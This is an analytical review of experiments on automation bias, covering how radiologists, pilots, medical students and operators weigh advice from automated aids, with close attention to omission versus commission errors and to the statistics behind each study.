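*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 227 professional radiologists and found that they used an AI too little. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of two broad kinds of abnormality, cloudy areas in the lungs and problems in the heart or the centre of the chest. The researchers varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019, which gave a probability for each kind of abnormality. The radiologists had read about its accuracy and studied 50 examples of its output, and they knew it used only the X-ray.

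One group of 159 radiologists saw each patient once. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four experimental conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient, and 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. With these last two groups, the researchers could compare a radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. Since most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

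The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but got worse when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out on average.

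To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining evidence. It is easiest to follow in odds, where a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its strength, which for an AI's prediction means how many times more likely that prediction is in patients who have the condition than in patients who don't. The researchers fitted the formula

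log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b = 1 and d = 1, provided the strength of the AI's evidence is measured without counting anything the radiologist already knew. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so a prediction strong enough to multiply the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "automation bias" only for people who give the AI more weight than their own information, and these radiologists gave it less.

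Underweighting can't explain why the AI sometimes made the radiologists perform worse, because someone who moves too little in the right direction doesn't end up worse off. The researchers attribute this to the radiologists also treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose half of the patients with a certain history have a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray leads the radiologist to put the probability at 80%. The AI responds to the same shadow and also gives 80%. If the radiologist treats this as new evidence at full strength, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. That counts the shadow twice, and the right answer is still 80%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would say about 83%, so giving the AI too little weight offsets most of the error from double-counting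 in this case.

Double-counting can also move people's estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist examines a faint shadow, dismisses it and settles on 5%. The AI gives 30% because of the same shadow. Since 30% is above the usual 10%, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will move up to 17%, or to about 7% if they give the AI a quarter of its weight, even though they had already considered the shadow and had no reason to move up. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

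Agarwal and colleagues also identified the 22.5% of readings in which double-counting should mislead a radiologist. In these readings, the AI increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points, though correct use would have reduced it by 8.5. Given how the radiologists used the AI, the best policy was to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see its prediction.

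These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that people over-rely on machines. Most of the radiologists would have done better by copying the AI. An experimenter who looked only at cases where the AI's prediction was misleading could still find that it had caused errors, and might conclude that the radiologists trusted the AI too much. Advising them to trust it less would prevent some of those errors, but would also make them less accurate when its prediction was confident and right.

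The results also give little support to the effort and authority explanations in this setting. Radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Most discounted the AI, although only 16% of those surveyed thought it was inaccurate. But the AI gave a probability and the radiologists had to enter their own for every patient, which made it harder to defer to than the single suggested category in the mammography study. The averages also cover radiologists who behaved differently from one another, and 48% improved with the AI.

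The estimate of 0.26 depends on the best-fitting model, in which radiologists ignore the overlap. In a version that fully accounts for the overlap, b is 0.53, still well below the weight on their own information. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis.

Anchoring could produce much of the same pattern. A radiologist whose estimate is 5% and who drifts towards the AI's 30% will also move up, without any view about whether the evidence is independent. The two accounts predict different results when the AI's number lies between the usual rate and the radiologist's own estimate. For example, 10% of patients might have the condition, with the radiologist's estimate at 60% and the AI's at 30%. Treating the AI as independent evidence should then move the radiologist above 60%, because 30% is higher than the usual rate, whereas anchoring on the AI's number should move the radiologist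 below 60%.

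## Omission and commission errors compared

Mosier and Skitka call both omission and commission errors automation bias, which implies that they have the same cause. But people might miss an unannounced fault because they aren't watching, and follow a wrong directive because they believe it. If the errors share a cause, anything that makes one rarer should usually make the other rarer too. If they have different causes, an experimenter should be able to change the rate of one without changing the rate of the other.

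### Both errors in the same students

Skitka's flight simulator let researchers count omission and commission errors in the same people. The software, W/PANES (Workload/Performance Simulation), came from NASA's Ames Research Center. Students flew eight trials of 8 minutes 20 seconds each, with an event every 40 seconds on average. A gauge that went into the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't press its button, so a student could miss the event and never find out.

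Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and followed 65% of its false directives. Skitka's NASA report also lists their accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but missing 41% of them implies 59%. Aviation Today's summary of the 1999 journal version gave 41% as the share of events missed and 65% as the error rate on false directives. The 65% accuracy figure in the NASA report may therefore be the commission error rate, reported in the wrong place.

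The 65% commission rate and 41% omission rate don't show that false directives do more harm than silence, because only the omission rate has an unaided baseline. The omission rate also measures only whether students noticed an event, because a student who pressed the wrong button in response didn't count as having missed it.

The students' questionnaires offer some evidence of a shared cause. Agreement that the monitor had let them off-load responsibility had a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Believing that the monitor made their responses more accurate had correlations of 0.44 and 0.59. Students who thought the monitor often gave wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds. (Skitka's text describes this last relationship the other way round, but the table correlates errors with the estimated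 share of failures, and those correlations are negative.)

Because the students answered after the task, these correlations can't show that handing over responsibility caused the errors. The estimates of how many directives were wrong have the same weakness, since someone who had caught several would naturally guess that there were more. With only 39 students in the analysis, chance could well explain the gap between 0.44 and 0.66, so the gap is poor evidence that responsibility matters more for one error than for the other.

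Skitka's table relates each type of error to the questionnaire, but not to the other type. It would be more informative to know whether the students who missed the most events also followed the most false directives.

### Training that changed only one error

In a second study, Skitka tried to reduce both kinds of error. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems.

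Each crew received one of three sets of instructions. The experimenters told one group that they could check the monitor's directives against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check every directive, but the experimenters explained to them what omission and commission errors were and how to prevent each one. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

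Crews who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six false directives, compared with 3.84 for those told that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member made a significant difference. Nothing significantly changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The abstract of the journal version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 article, also reports that learning about the errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

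It is surprising that adding a second crew member did not detectably reduce the number of missed events. If two people watched independently and each missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would miss only about 10% of them, or 0.6 out of six. A fall that large should have been detectable with 48 crews of each size. The co-pilots may have been too busy with their multiplication, or each person may have relied on the other. Both may also have relied on the monitor, in which case they would tend to miss the same events.

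The training result is weaker evidence for separate causes than it looks, because the experiment was much less able to detect a change in omission errors. Training cut commission errors by about a third. The same proportional cut in omission errors would have been only about 0.6 of an event, because crews made fewer of them to begin with. With 32 crews in each training group and the variation Skitka reports, a comparison of two groups would detect a fall of that size less than a third of the time.

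A significant effect on one type of error but not the other doesn't establish that the effects differ. Skitka would have had to test directly whether commission errors fell more than omission errors.

In a 2001 study, Mosier and colleagues trained professional aircrews, and the training had no effect. The students' improvement may have been due to chance, or pilots may have firmer habits that a short explanation doesn't change. The strength of the message could matter too. In one experiment in Kunar and Watson (2023), *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling participants about the drawbacks of an aid for reading mammograms made no difference, but a stronger warning in the next experiment reduced overreliance.

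### Missing prompts and false prompts on mammograms

Computer-aided detection tools for mammography can lead experienced professionals to make both errors. The tools mark suspicious areas with prompts, and the reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. A reader makes an omission error by missing a cancer that the tool did not mark, and a commission error by recalling a healthy patient because of a false prompt.

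In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers the mammograms of 60 patients, along with the CAD tool's prompts. Thirty of the patients had cancer, and the researchers chose cases so that the tool had failed to mark 20 of these cancers correctly. The readers recalled only 52% of the patients with cancer.

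The researchers hadn't planned to compare this with unaided reading, but the result was so low that they wondered whether the cases were simply hard. They showed the same mammograms to 19 other readers without prompts. These readers recalled significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for those the tool had failed to prompt correctly.

The two groups had similar experience, but the researchers couldn't assign readers to them at random, because they thought of the second study only after seeing the results of the first. All 20 of the readers with prompts had also used the tool in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers instead of two-thirds. The researchers tried to keep the readers from noticing the change. The readers may therefore have made some of their omission errors because they relied on the tool as much as had been appropriate in the earlier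 trial.

In that earlier trial, fifty readers each examined 180 cases with and without prompts, and on average they were about equally accurate either way. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) checked which spots the readers had marked in 2,889 of their paper reports on patients with cancer. Readers were less likely to detect a cancerous spot when it had no prompt, and more likely to classify a harmless spot as cancer when it had one. Correct prompts helped, especially when less accurate readers faced subtle cancers. The tool therefore caused both kinds of error, but its benefits could offset them in the average.

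Counting recalled patients can also hide errors when a reader overlooks a tumour but recalls the patient because of a false prompt on a harmless spot. The reader has made both an omission and a commission error, yet the usual scoring treats the recall as correct. In about 13.5% of recalls for the less obvious cancers, the reader had not correctly identified the cancerous area. There were 196 such recalls with the tool and 196 without it, so prompts did not make them more common overall. But counting only recalls doesn't show which of them the prompts caused.

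The mammography work also undermines the idea that omission errors are always failures to look. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009), the researchers describe three ways in which a missing prompt could lead to a missed cancer:

- The reader searches the image less thoroughly.
- The reader finds a suspicious spot but dismisses it because the tool didn't mark it.
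- The reader demands stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient without a prompt.

Only the first is a failure to search. In the other two, the reader sees the evidence but gives it too little weight, which is also a proposed explanation for commission errors. The same kind of omission error can therefore have different causes in different readers.

False prompts can also cause omission errors. Radiologists want to understand why each prompt is there, and every false one takes time and concentration away from the rest of the image. Even a reader who completely distrusts the tool could miss a cancer because of this extra work. Alberdi and colleagues found that the tool's harmful effects could coexist with mistrust of it, which is hard to explain if all such errors come from deference.

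### When advice disappears and when it is wrong

After people catch an aid making one kind of mistake, they may become more careful about the other. For example, a student in Skitka's simulator who noticed a false directive might watch the gauges more closely afterwards and catch the next unannounced event. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by looking only at the first failure.

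Their participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Two groups had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. It then stopped giving advice to one group and gave wrong advice to the other. A control group had no aid. Both failures increased the participants' workload and made them slower and less accurate. Losing the advice mainly slowed them down, while wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more.

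Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency. A single cause could also produce both effects. A participant who had stopped checking the aid and copied whatever diagnosis it gave would answer wrongly when the advice was wrong. With no advice to copy, the same participant would have to work out the diagnosis alone, which takes longer but may still succeed.

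The missing advice in this experiment was also easier to notice than a missing alert from Skitka's monitor. Someone with a fault to diagnose can see that the usual diagnosis hasn't arrived, but a student watching a flight display sees no alert whether the monitor has missed an event or there is nothing to report.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both omission and commission errors against an unaided baseline, which Skitka could do only for omissions. They asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one harmful drug that the student should leave out. For three patients, the software correctly warned about this drug. For another three, it missed the harmful drug and falsely warned about a safe one. The remaining three had no automated warnings. A drug reference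 was always available, and students knew to follow it if it disagreed with the software.

| Software | Failed to detect the harmful drug (omission) | Left out a safe drug (commission) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warnings | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warnings | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong warnings | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Incorrect software raised omission errors by 28.7 percentage points and commission errors by 56.9, about twice as much. But students without warnings already missed nearly half of the harmful drugs, so omission errors had less room to rise. As a share of the largest possible increase, the two effects were about the same, at 56% for omission errors (28.7 of 50.9 points) and 61% for commission errors (56.9 of 92.6 points).

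However, the two failures always occurred together. A student who had just dealt with a false warning might have thought they had found the patient's only problem and stopped looking for others. The false warning, rather than the missing one, could therefore have caused some of the extra omission errors. Separating the effects would require some patients with only a missing warning and others with only a false one.

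This experiment helps rule out a general preference for action as the source of both errors. In Skitka's simulator, students made commission errors by pressing a button and omission errors by doing nothing. Here, a commission error meant leaving a drug out and an omission error usually meant prescribing one, yet both errors still increased. Saving effort might have contributed to the commission errors, because students could accept a warning by removing the drug but had to give a reason to override it.

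Lyell and colleagues also tried to make the task more demanding. Some patients had 17 pieces of information to consider instead of six, and eight drugs instead of three. For others, the software interrupted the student with a dose calculation. Neither change significantly affected omission or commission errors when the software was wrong. This result may not count against the attention explanation, because neither change clearly made the task harder. Students without warnings missed the harmful drug about as often in long cases (48.3%) as in short ones (45.8%), and the interruptions left partly completed orders on the screen, so students could easily pick up where they had stopped.

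### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Researchers who study alarms make a similar distinction between two ways of following a warning system. Joachim Meyer uses "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for taking no action because the system indicates that all is well. Someone who leaves the house when the smoke alarm sounds is complying with it, and someone who goes to sleep because it is silent is relying on it. According to Alberdi and colleagues, too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

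If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance. Someone whose smoke alarm sounds whenever they make toast would start ignoring it but still sleep soundly when it was silent. If the alarm had instead once failed to detect a fire, they would check the kitchen before bed but still leave the house when it sounded.

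Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested whether reliance and compliance are independent in a 2007 experiment. Students tracked a target and monitored a system with an automated aid. An aid prone to misses seemed to affect only reliance, but an aid prone to false alarms affected both, so the two are not fully independent.

This asymmetry may have more to do with what people notice than with how they respond. Someone who checks a false alarm learns immediately that it was false, while a missed event may go unnoticed, as in Skitka's simulator. False alarms could then lower a person's opinion of the whole system, even when it gives no alarm. Wickens and colleagues note that false alarms generally cause more problems than misses in alerting systems.

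Reliance can also be deliberate. Wickens and Dixon argue that busy operators may depend on a system they know is unreliable because doing so saves attention for other tasks. Moray and Inagaki similarly argue that a good strategy will miss some failures. Deliberate reliance also explains why warning people that the monitor can fail may not reduce omission errors, since they may already know this and have no attention to spare.

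In another mammography experiment, reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), participants missed 26% of cancers when the prompts appeared automatically and 32% when they had to ask for them. But they raised more false alarms with automatic prompts, 30% compared with 17%. These figures include cases where the aid was right, so they don't measure omission and commission errors alone. Both differences could also have the same cause, since automatic prompts might make people more willing to report a cancer, which would reduce misses and increase false alarms.

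### How visibility could produce the difference

A false directive is easier to check than a silent failure, even for a student equally willing to check both. A student who receives a directive knows when to look and which instrument to check, but has to keep watching the gauges to catch every unannounced event.

In Skitka's first experiment, the monitor gave 94 directives, so a student could catch every false one with 94 glances. To be sure of catching every unannounced gauge event, the student would have to look at the gauges at least once every ten seconds, or about 400 times over the session.

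Suppose training persuades a student to make 30 extra checks. If they check 30 directives that they would otherwise have followed without checking, they will catch about 32% of the false directives, or nearly two out of six. If they look at the gauges at 30 random moments, each look can catch only an event that began in the previous ten seconds. The 30 looks cover at most 300 of the session's 4,000 seconds, so they will catch about 7.5% of the unannounced gauge events, or fewer than one out of six. The same number of extra checks therefore prevents about four times as many commission errors as omission errors.

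Even if the training in Skitka's study really had a smaller effect on omission errors than on commission errors, both could have had a single cause, checking too little. The difference would rule out only the claim that a remedy for one error must work equally well for the other. People could still make both errors because they are saving effort or because they don't have enough attention to spare.

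The visibility of a prompt can also affect readers. In *The message matters* (2024), Patterson and Kunar point out that a bright mark on a mammogram attracts attention and covers some of the tissue. A false mark could therefore make a reader concentrate on the wrong area and miss a tumour elsewhere, whether or not the reader believes the aid. A tool that fails silently does not draw attention to the wrong place, so the two failures differ in what people look at as well as in what the aid tells them.

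A fairer comparison would make both failures equally visible. For example, the monitor could display either "gauge 2 is in the red zone" or "gauge 2 is normal" every 40 seconds, with each message wrong equally often. One glance at the gauge would then be enough to prevent either error. If training still reduced only commission errors, in an experiment large enough to detect a change in either kind of error, a difference in visibility could not explain the result.

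Lyell and colleagues' prescribing task came closer to this than Skitka's simulator did. The software checked each drug as the student entered it, so the student knew when to expect a warning and which drug a missing warning applied to. When the software was wrong, it had a similar effect on omission and commission errors, after adjusting for how often students made each without its help. This is consistent with a shared cause, but the missing and false warnings always occurred together, and two different causes could happen to produce effects of similar size.

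Skitka concluded that both errors are mainly failures of vigilance. This is plausible for omission errors in the simulator, because the gauges were easy to read and students without the monitor almost never missed an event. For commission errors, the conclusion depends on whether the students who followed false directives had looked at the gauges first, and neither simulator study recorded where they looked.

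## Failing to look, or looking and discounting

Skitka tested whether students who followed false directives had overlooked the gauges or discounted them by writing scenarios in which nobody had to check any gauges. In one, 70 students imagined being a pilot whose computer reports a fire in the first engine while the gauges show the second one failing. Before choosing an engine to shut down, the students answered questions about what each source recommended, which made the contradiction hard to miss.

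Each student then made the choice 18 times with different details. The computer and the gauges were each right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the nearest airport was close by or far away. (Skitka's report also gives the highest reliability as 99%.) Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and averaged the scores. A student who always followed the computer would score +1, and one who followed each source half the time would score 0.

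Other students answered similar questions about a car and a nuclear reactor. In both scenarios, the computer and the gauges conflicted on whether something was overheating.

| Scenario | Students | Average score | Choices that followed the computer | 95% confidence interval for that share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | 70 | 0.01 | 50.5% | 46% to 55% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 49.5% | 43% to 56% |
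| Nuclear reactor | 61 | 0.04 | 52% | 44% to 60% |

None of the averages differed significantly from zero. They should have been well above zero if people complied with a computer regardless of its accuracy. In the airplane scenario, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than seeing them and discounting them.

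The accuracy figures in the scenarios might have corrected an inflated opinion of computers. The students in the flight simulator also knew which source to believe, yet they followed most of the monitor's false directives. However, they heard about accuracy only at the start, while the scenarios repeated the figures with every choice.

### Differences between students

An average near zero could come from combining one group that always prefers computers with another that always prefers gauges. In the airplane scenario, the students' scores did cluster around −0.33 and +0.33.

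These clusters don't necessarily mean that anyone discounted better evidence. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in another six, and the two were equally reliable in the remaining six. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score (6 − 6 + 6) / 18 = 0.33 by choosing the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by choosing the gauges in every tie. Neither preference reduces accuracy. A student could score above 0.33 only by sometimes following the computer when the gauges were more reliable.

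Skitka also looked for personality traits that correlated with following the computer. Closed-mindedness did in the airplane scenario (a correlation of 0.26), intolerance of ambiguity did in the car scenario (0.26), and a preference for order did in the reactor scenario (0.27). No trait predicted following the computer in more than one scenario. Skitka tested about ten traits each time, so some of these correlations may be due to chance.

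### The bias towards action

Skitka's monitor always told students to press a button, while the gauges usually indicated no action or a different button. Some students might have followed a false directive because they preferred acting to doing nothing, whatever they thought of the monitor.

The car and reactor scenarios tested this possibility. For half of the students, the computer reported a problem and the gauges showed none, and for the other half it was the reverse. In the reactor scenario, the average score was 0.36 when the computer indicated that a shutdown was needed and −0.38 when the gauges did, which means students chose to shut down the reactor about 68% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second.

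The results for each scenario are better evidence against deference than the overall average. Students tended to shut down the reactor, but no more often when the warning came from the computer. This tendency was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students tended to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood, whichever source reported the problem. In a dangerous neighbourhood, where stopping was also risky, they showed no overall preference.

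Skitka calls this an action bias because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But acting on the less reliable source can be correct when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports that the reactor is overheating, and gauges that are right 90% of the time show that it isn't. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand and the two sources make independent mistakes, the chance that the reactor is overheating is

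(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

Shutting down is then the better choice if ignoring a real problem is more than 2.25 times as bad as shutting down needlessly. If the chance of overheating was only 1% beforehand, ignoring a real problem would have to be about 220 times as bad. The scenarios didn't specify the initial chance of overheating or how bad each mistake would be, so we can't tell from them whether the students acted too readily.

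### The limits of choices on paper

The students responding to the scenarios had unlimited time, no joystick to control and no lives to protect. Someone who says they would trust the gauges may still hesitate to overrule a computer flashing a fire warning. Seeing two reliability figures together 18 times also encourages people to compare them, which a busy pilot may not think to do.

The scenarios therefore show that students don't generally prefer computers when they can calmly compare the evidence. They are weaker evidence that the simulator students hadn't looked at the gauges, because that conclusion relies on comparing different people doing very different tasks. A closer test would pause the flight simulator whenever the monitor gave a false directive, show half the students the relevant gauge reading next to the directive, and check whether their errors disappeared.

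### A simulator that records what people check

AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, lets researchers see which evidence people open before they accept a diagnosis. The software keeps the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity of a spacecraft cabin within set limits. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an alarm comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The operator has to order the right repair. Each reading that would confirm or refute the diagnosis is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then stays visible for ten seconds. Operators also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

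*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) defines a complete check for each fault. The simplest faults require two readings, and those of medium difficulty require three or four. The hardest require two readings and two test actions, such as adjusting the system to see how it responds. An operator who skips any step required for a fault before ordering a repair has checked incompletely.

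Moray and Inagaki object that a full check may not be worth the effort. Their objection applies when researchers use this standard to decide whether someone was careless, but not when they use it to find out whether the contradicting evidence had been on the operator's screen.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had used the same simulation in a 2008 experiment with 24 participants. The 21% who followed a wrong diagnosis had generally checked the aid's diagnoses less thoroughly than the others.

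Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found a much higher rate in a similar experiment the same year, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Of 23 participants, 74% followed a wrong diagnosis. About 80% of those who did had checked incompletely. The other three or four people had opened all the readings that proved the aid wrong.

Over the first nine faults, while the aid was still right, the people who made this error opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who later caught the wrong diagnosis. This fits the idea that commission errors come from a habit of not looking. But nobody assigned people to check more or less, and those who checked more may also have understood the system better.

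### People who opened every reading

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand, then randomly assigned 14 to continue alone and 42 to work with an aid. The aid came in three versions. All gave the same diagnoses, but one also recommended what to do next, and another carried out the repair once the student approved it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

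Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed this fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough for trained students to interpret, at least when they had no suggested answer. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, and the version of the aid they used made no significant difference.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to refute the diagnosis. Overall, the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as much of the necessary evidence as those who caught it. Over the session, the students gradually stopped opening readings that were merely useful, but they kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones, so they had not become generally careless.

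Students who caught the aid's mistake and students who followed it spent equally long on each reading while the aid was right. When it was wrong, those who caught the mistake slowed down, while those who followed it spent no more time than usual. The students who followed it had opened the readings, as their training required, but Manzey and colleagues suggest that they had stopped paying attention to them.

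The timings have other possible explanations. People slow down after noticing something odd, so the longer times may have resulted from catching the contradiction. A student who noticed the contradiction but immediately decided the aid was right would also have moved on at the usual speed, so the timings are evidence against long deliberation but not against quick deference. The comparison also combined the 11 students who had opened everything with the seven who hadn't, so it doesn't isolate the people whose errors most need explaining.

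### Asking people what they saw

Manzey and colleagues recognised that the timings weren't conclusive, so they ran a second experiment with 88 other students. They gave the students the most automated version of the aid and stopped each student's simulation as soon as the student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. The students then reported what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how those readings compared with each other. The researchers checked the answers against a record of the students' clicks.

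Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis. The table gives each type of error as a share of those 11, with exact confidence intervals.

| What the student had done | Students | Share | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checked incompletely | 6 | 55% | 23% to 83% |
| Opened every necessary reading but couldn't recall them correctly | 4 | 36% | 11% to 69% |
| Opened every necessary reading and knew that they contradicted the aid | 1 | 9% | 0.2% to 41.3% |

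Three of the four students with poor recall said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right. They had opened that reading, and it was much too low. The fourth couldn't recall how two important readings compared. The student who knew about the contradiction couldn't clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway.

Discounting looks rare on these figures, but with only 11 errors, it could have caused anywhere from almost none of them to about two in five. The uncertainty is even greater for people who have the evidence in front of them, which is the case that best separates attention from authority. Only five students had opened everything and still followed the aid, and one of them discounted the evidence (20%, confidence interval 0.5% to 72%). Discounting could therefore be the usual reason people who check completely still make the error.

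*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes the same 88 students, so it adds no cases. In the first experiment, 11 more people opened everything and still followed the aid, but nobody asked them what they remembered.

### Whether poor recall means inattention

Four of the five students who had opened everything and accepted the wrong diagnosis failed to recall the readings correctly, compared with four of the 77 who rejected it. This difference may not mean that the five weren't paying attention, because the 77 had just used the readings to prove the aid wrong and so had a reason to remember them. People tend to remember a surprising number better than one they considered unimportant, even if they read both properly.

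A student might also have noticed the low nitrogen flow, decided the aid was right, and later remembered the flow as normal because the diagnosis implied it should be. Another might have remembered the low reading but not wanted to admit ignoring it, especially after being told to check the aid's diagnoses. Both would count as inattentive in the experiment, although they had discounted the evidence.

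Three students made the same mistake about the nitrogen flow, which is suggestive but doesn't settle the question. Their answer, "normal", fits the aid's diagnosis, but it is also a natural guess for someone who took nothing in.

An experimenter could test this by asking half the participants about the readings just before they order a repair and the other half just after. AutoCAMS suits this test because it can hide the readings while people answer. If people never took in the contradicting reading, they should misreport it equally often at both times, but if they change their memory to fit their decision, they should misreport it mainly after ordering the repair.

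Such an experiment would have to be larger than those of Manzey and colleagues. If 10% of participants misreported the readings after deciding and 1% did so before, the experimenter would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, some people might make up their minds, and adjust their memories, several seconds before they order the repair. Asking people about the readings before they decide could also make them reconsider and decide differently.

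Eye tracking would help with a different weakness, which is that a click shows only that a reading was on the screen. The person may have been looking at the carbon dioxide log. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier flight simulator experiment by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, in which pilots looked at the display of their flight computer's mode and still got the mode wrong. That is good evidence that people can look at information without taking it in, though a pilot can also read a mode correctly and misunderstand what it implies.

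The order in which people look at the readings could also help distinguish discounting from inattention. Someone who goes back to a reading that doesn't fit the diagnosis has probably noticed a problem, so if people often did this before accepting wrong advice, that would suggest discounting. Inattention would be more likely if their eyes moved past the contradicting reading just as they did past normal ones.

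Even if the recall test clearly shows that the evidence was lost through inattention, authority could still be the original cause. A student who is convinced that the aid is right has little reason to concentrate on readings that are supposed to confirm it, and might open them only because the instructions said to. Both explanations would then apply, because the aid's authority would have caused the inattention that led to the error.

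### The effect of seeing the aid fail

Manzey and colleagues also had the aid give half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 (20.5%) who had not seen the aid fail before. All of the students had been told that the aid could fail, so experiencing a failure seems to have had an effect beyond that of the warning. The result is fragile, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more student in the first group had made the error.

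The students who had seen a failure also checked more. Among those who worked with the aid for the full two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings while the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for the others. The first group therefore skipped only about a third as many readings (2.6% compared with 8.0%), so more complete checking could explain much of the fall in errors.

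The effect fits more than one explanation, because a failure both lowers people's opinion of an aid and makes them look harder. The students' later responses are more informative. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and gradually recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they continued to check almost everything. Their checking therefore didn't simply follow their current opinion of the aid, as it might have if deference controlled it. But their trust never quite reached the level of students who had seen no failure, so lingering doubt may explain some of the extra checking.

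A longer run of correct diagnoses didn't make people more likely to err. Of the students who had seen no early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. If reliable advice steadily reduces people's attention, more students should have erred after 20. The groups are too small to rule out such an effect, and it may take months rather than two hours to develop.

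The experience also seems to help only with the type of failure a person has seen. Bahner and colleagues let half of their participants discover during training that the aid sometimes failed to raise an alarm. When the aid later missed a fault for the first time, 18% of these participants missed it too, compared with 80% of those who had only heard that failures might happen. But the first group checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the second and was about as likely to follow the wrong diagnosis.

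This is hard to explain if people follow an aid because they regard it as a general authority. Discovering that it had missed two faults should then have made them doubt its diagnoses more too. Instead, they seem to have learned when they needed to look. A defender of the authority explanation could reply that people can trust a doctor's diagnoses while knowing that the doctor forgets appointments.

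The same experiment bears on whether omission and commission errors share a cause. People who followed the wrong diagnosis had made no more omission errors than people who caught it. In a larger experiment, this would suggest separate causes, but only six people caught the wrong diagnosis, so the experiment could easily have missed a relationship between the two kinds of error.

### When the evidence is less clear

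Both Skitka's scenarios and AutoCAMS use evidence that plainly contradicts the aid. This makes errors easy to identify but may also make discounting unusually rare. A faint shadow on a mammogram is much easier to dismiss than a nitrogen flow that is far too low, and Alberdi and colleagues suggested that readers sometimes dismiss such shadows when the computer aid has not marked them.

Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Beth Schroeder that falls between these cases. Pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on the wings or tail, some with help from an automated aid. When the aid was wrong, pilots who had it did worse than those who didn't, mainly because they followed its advice even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was.

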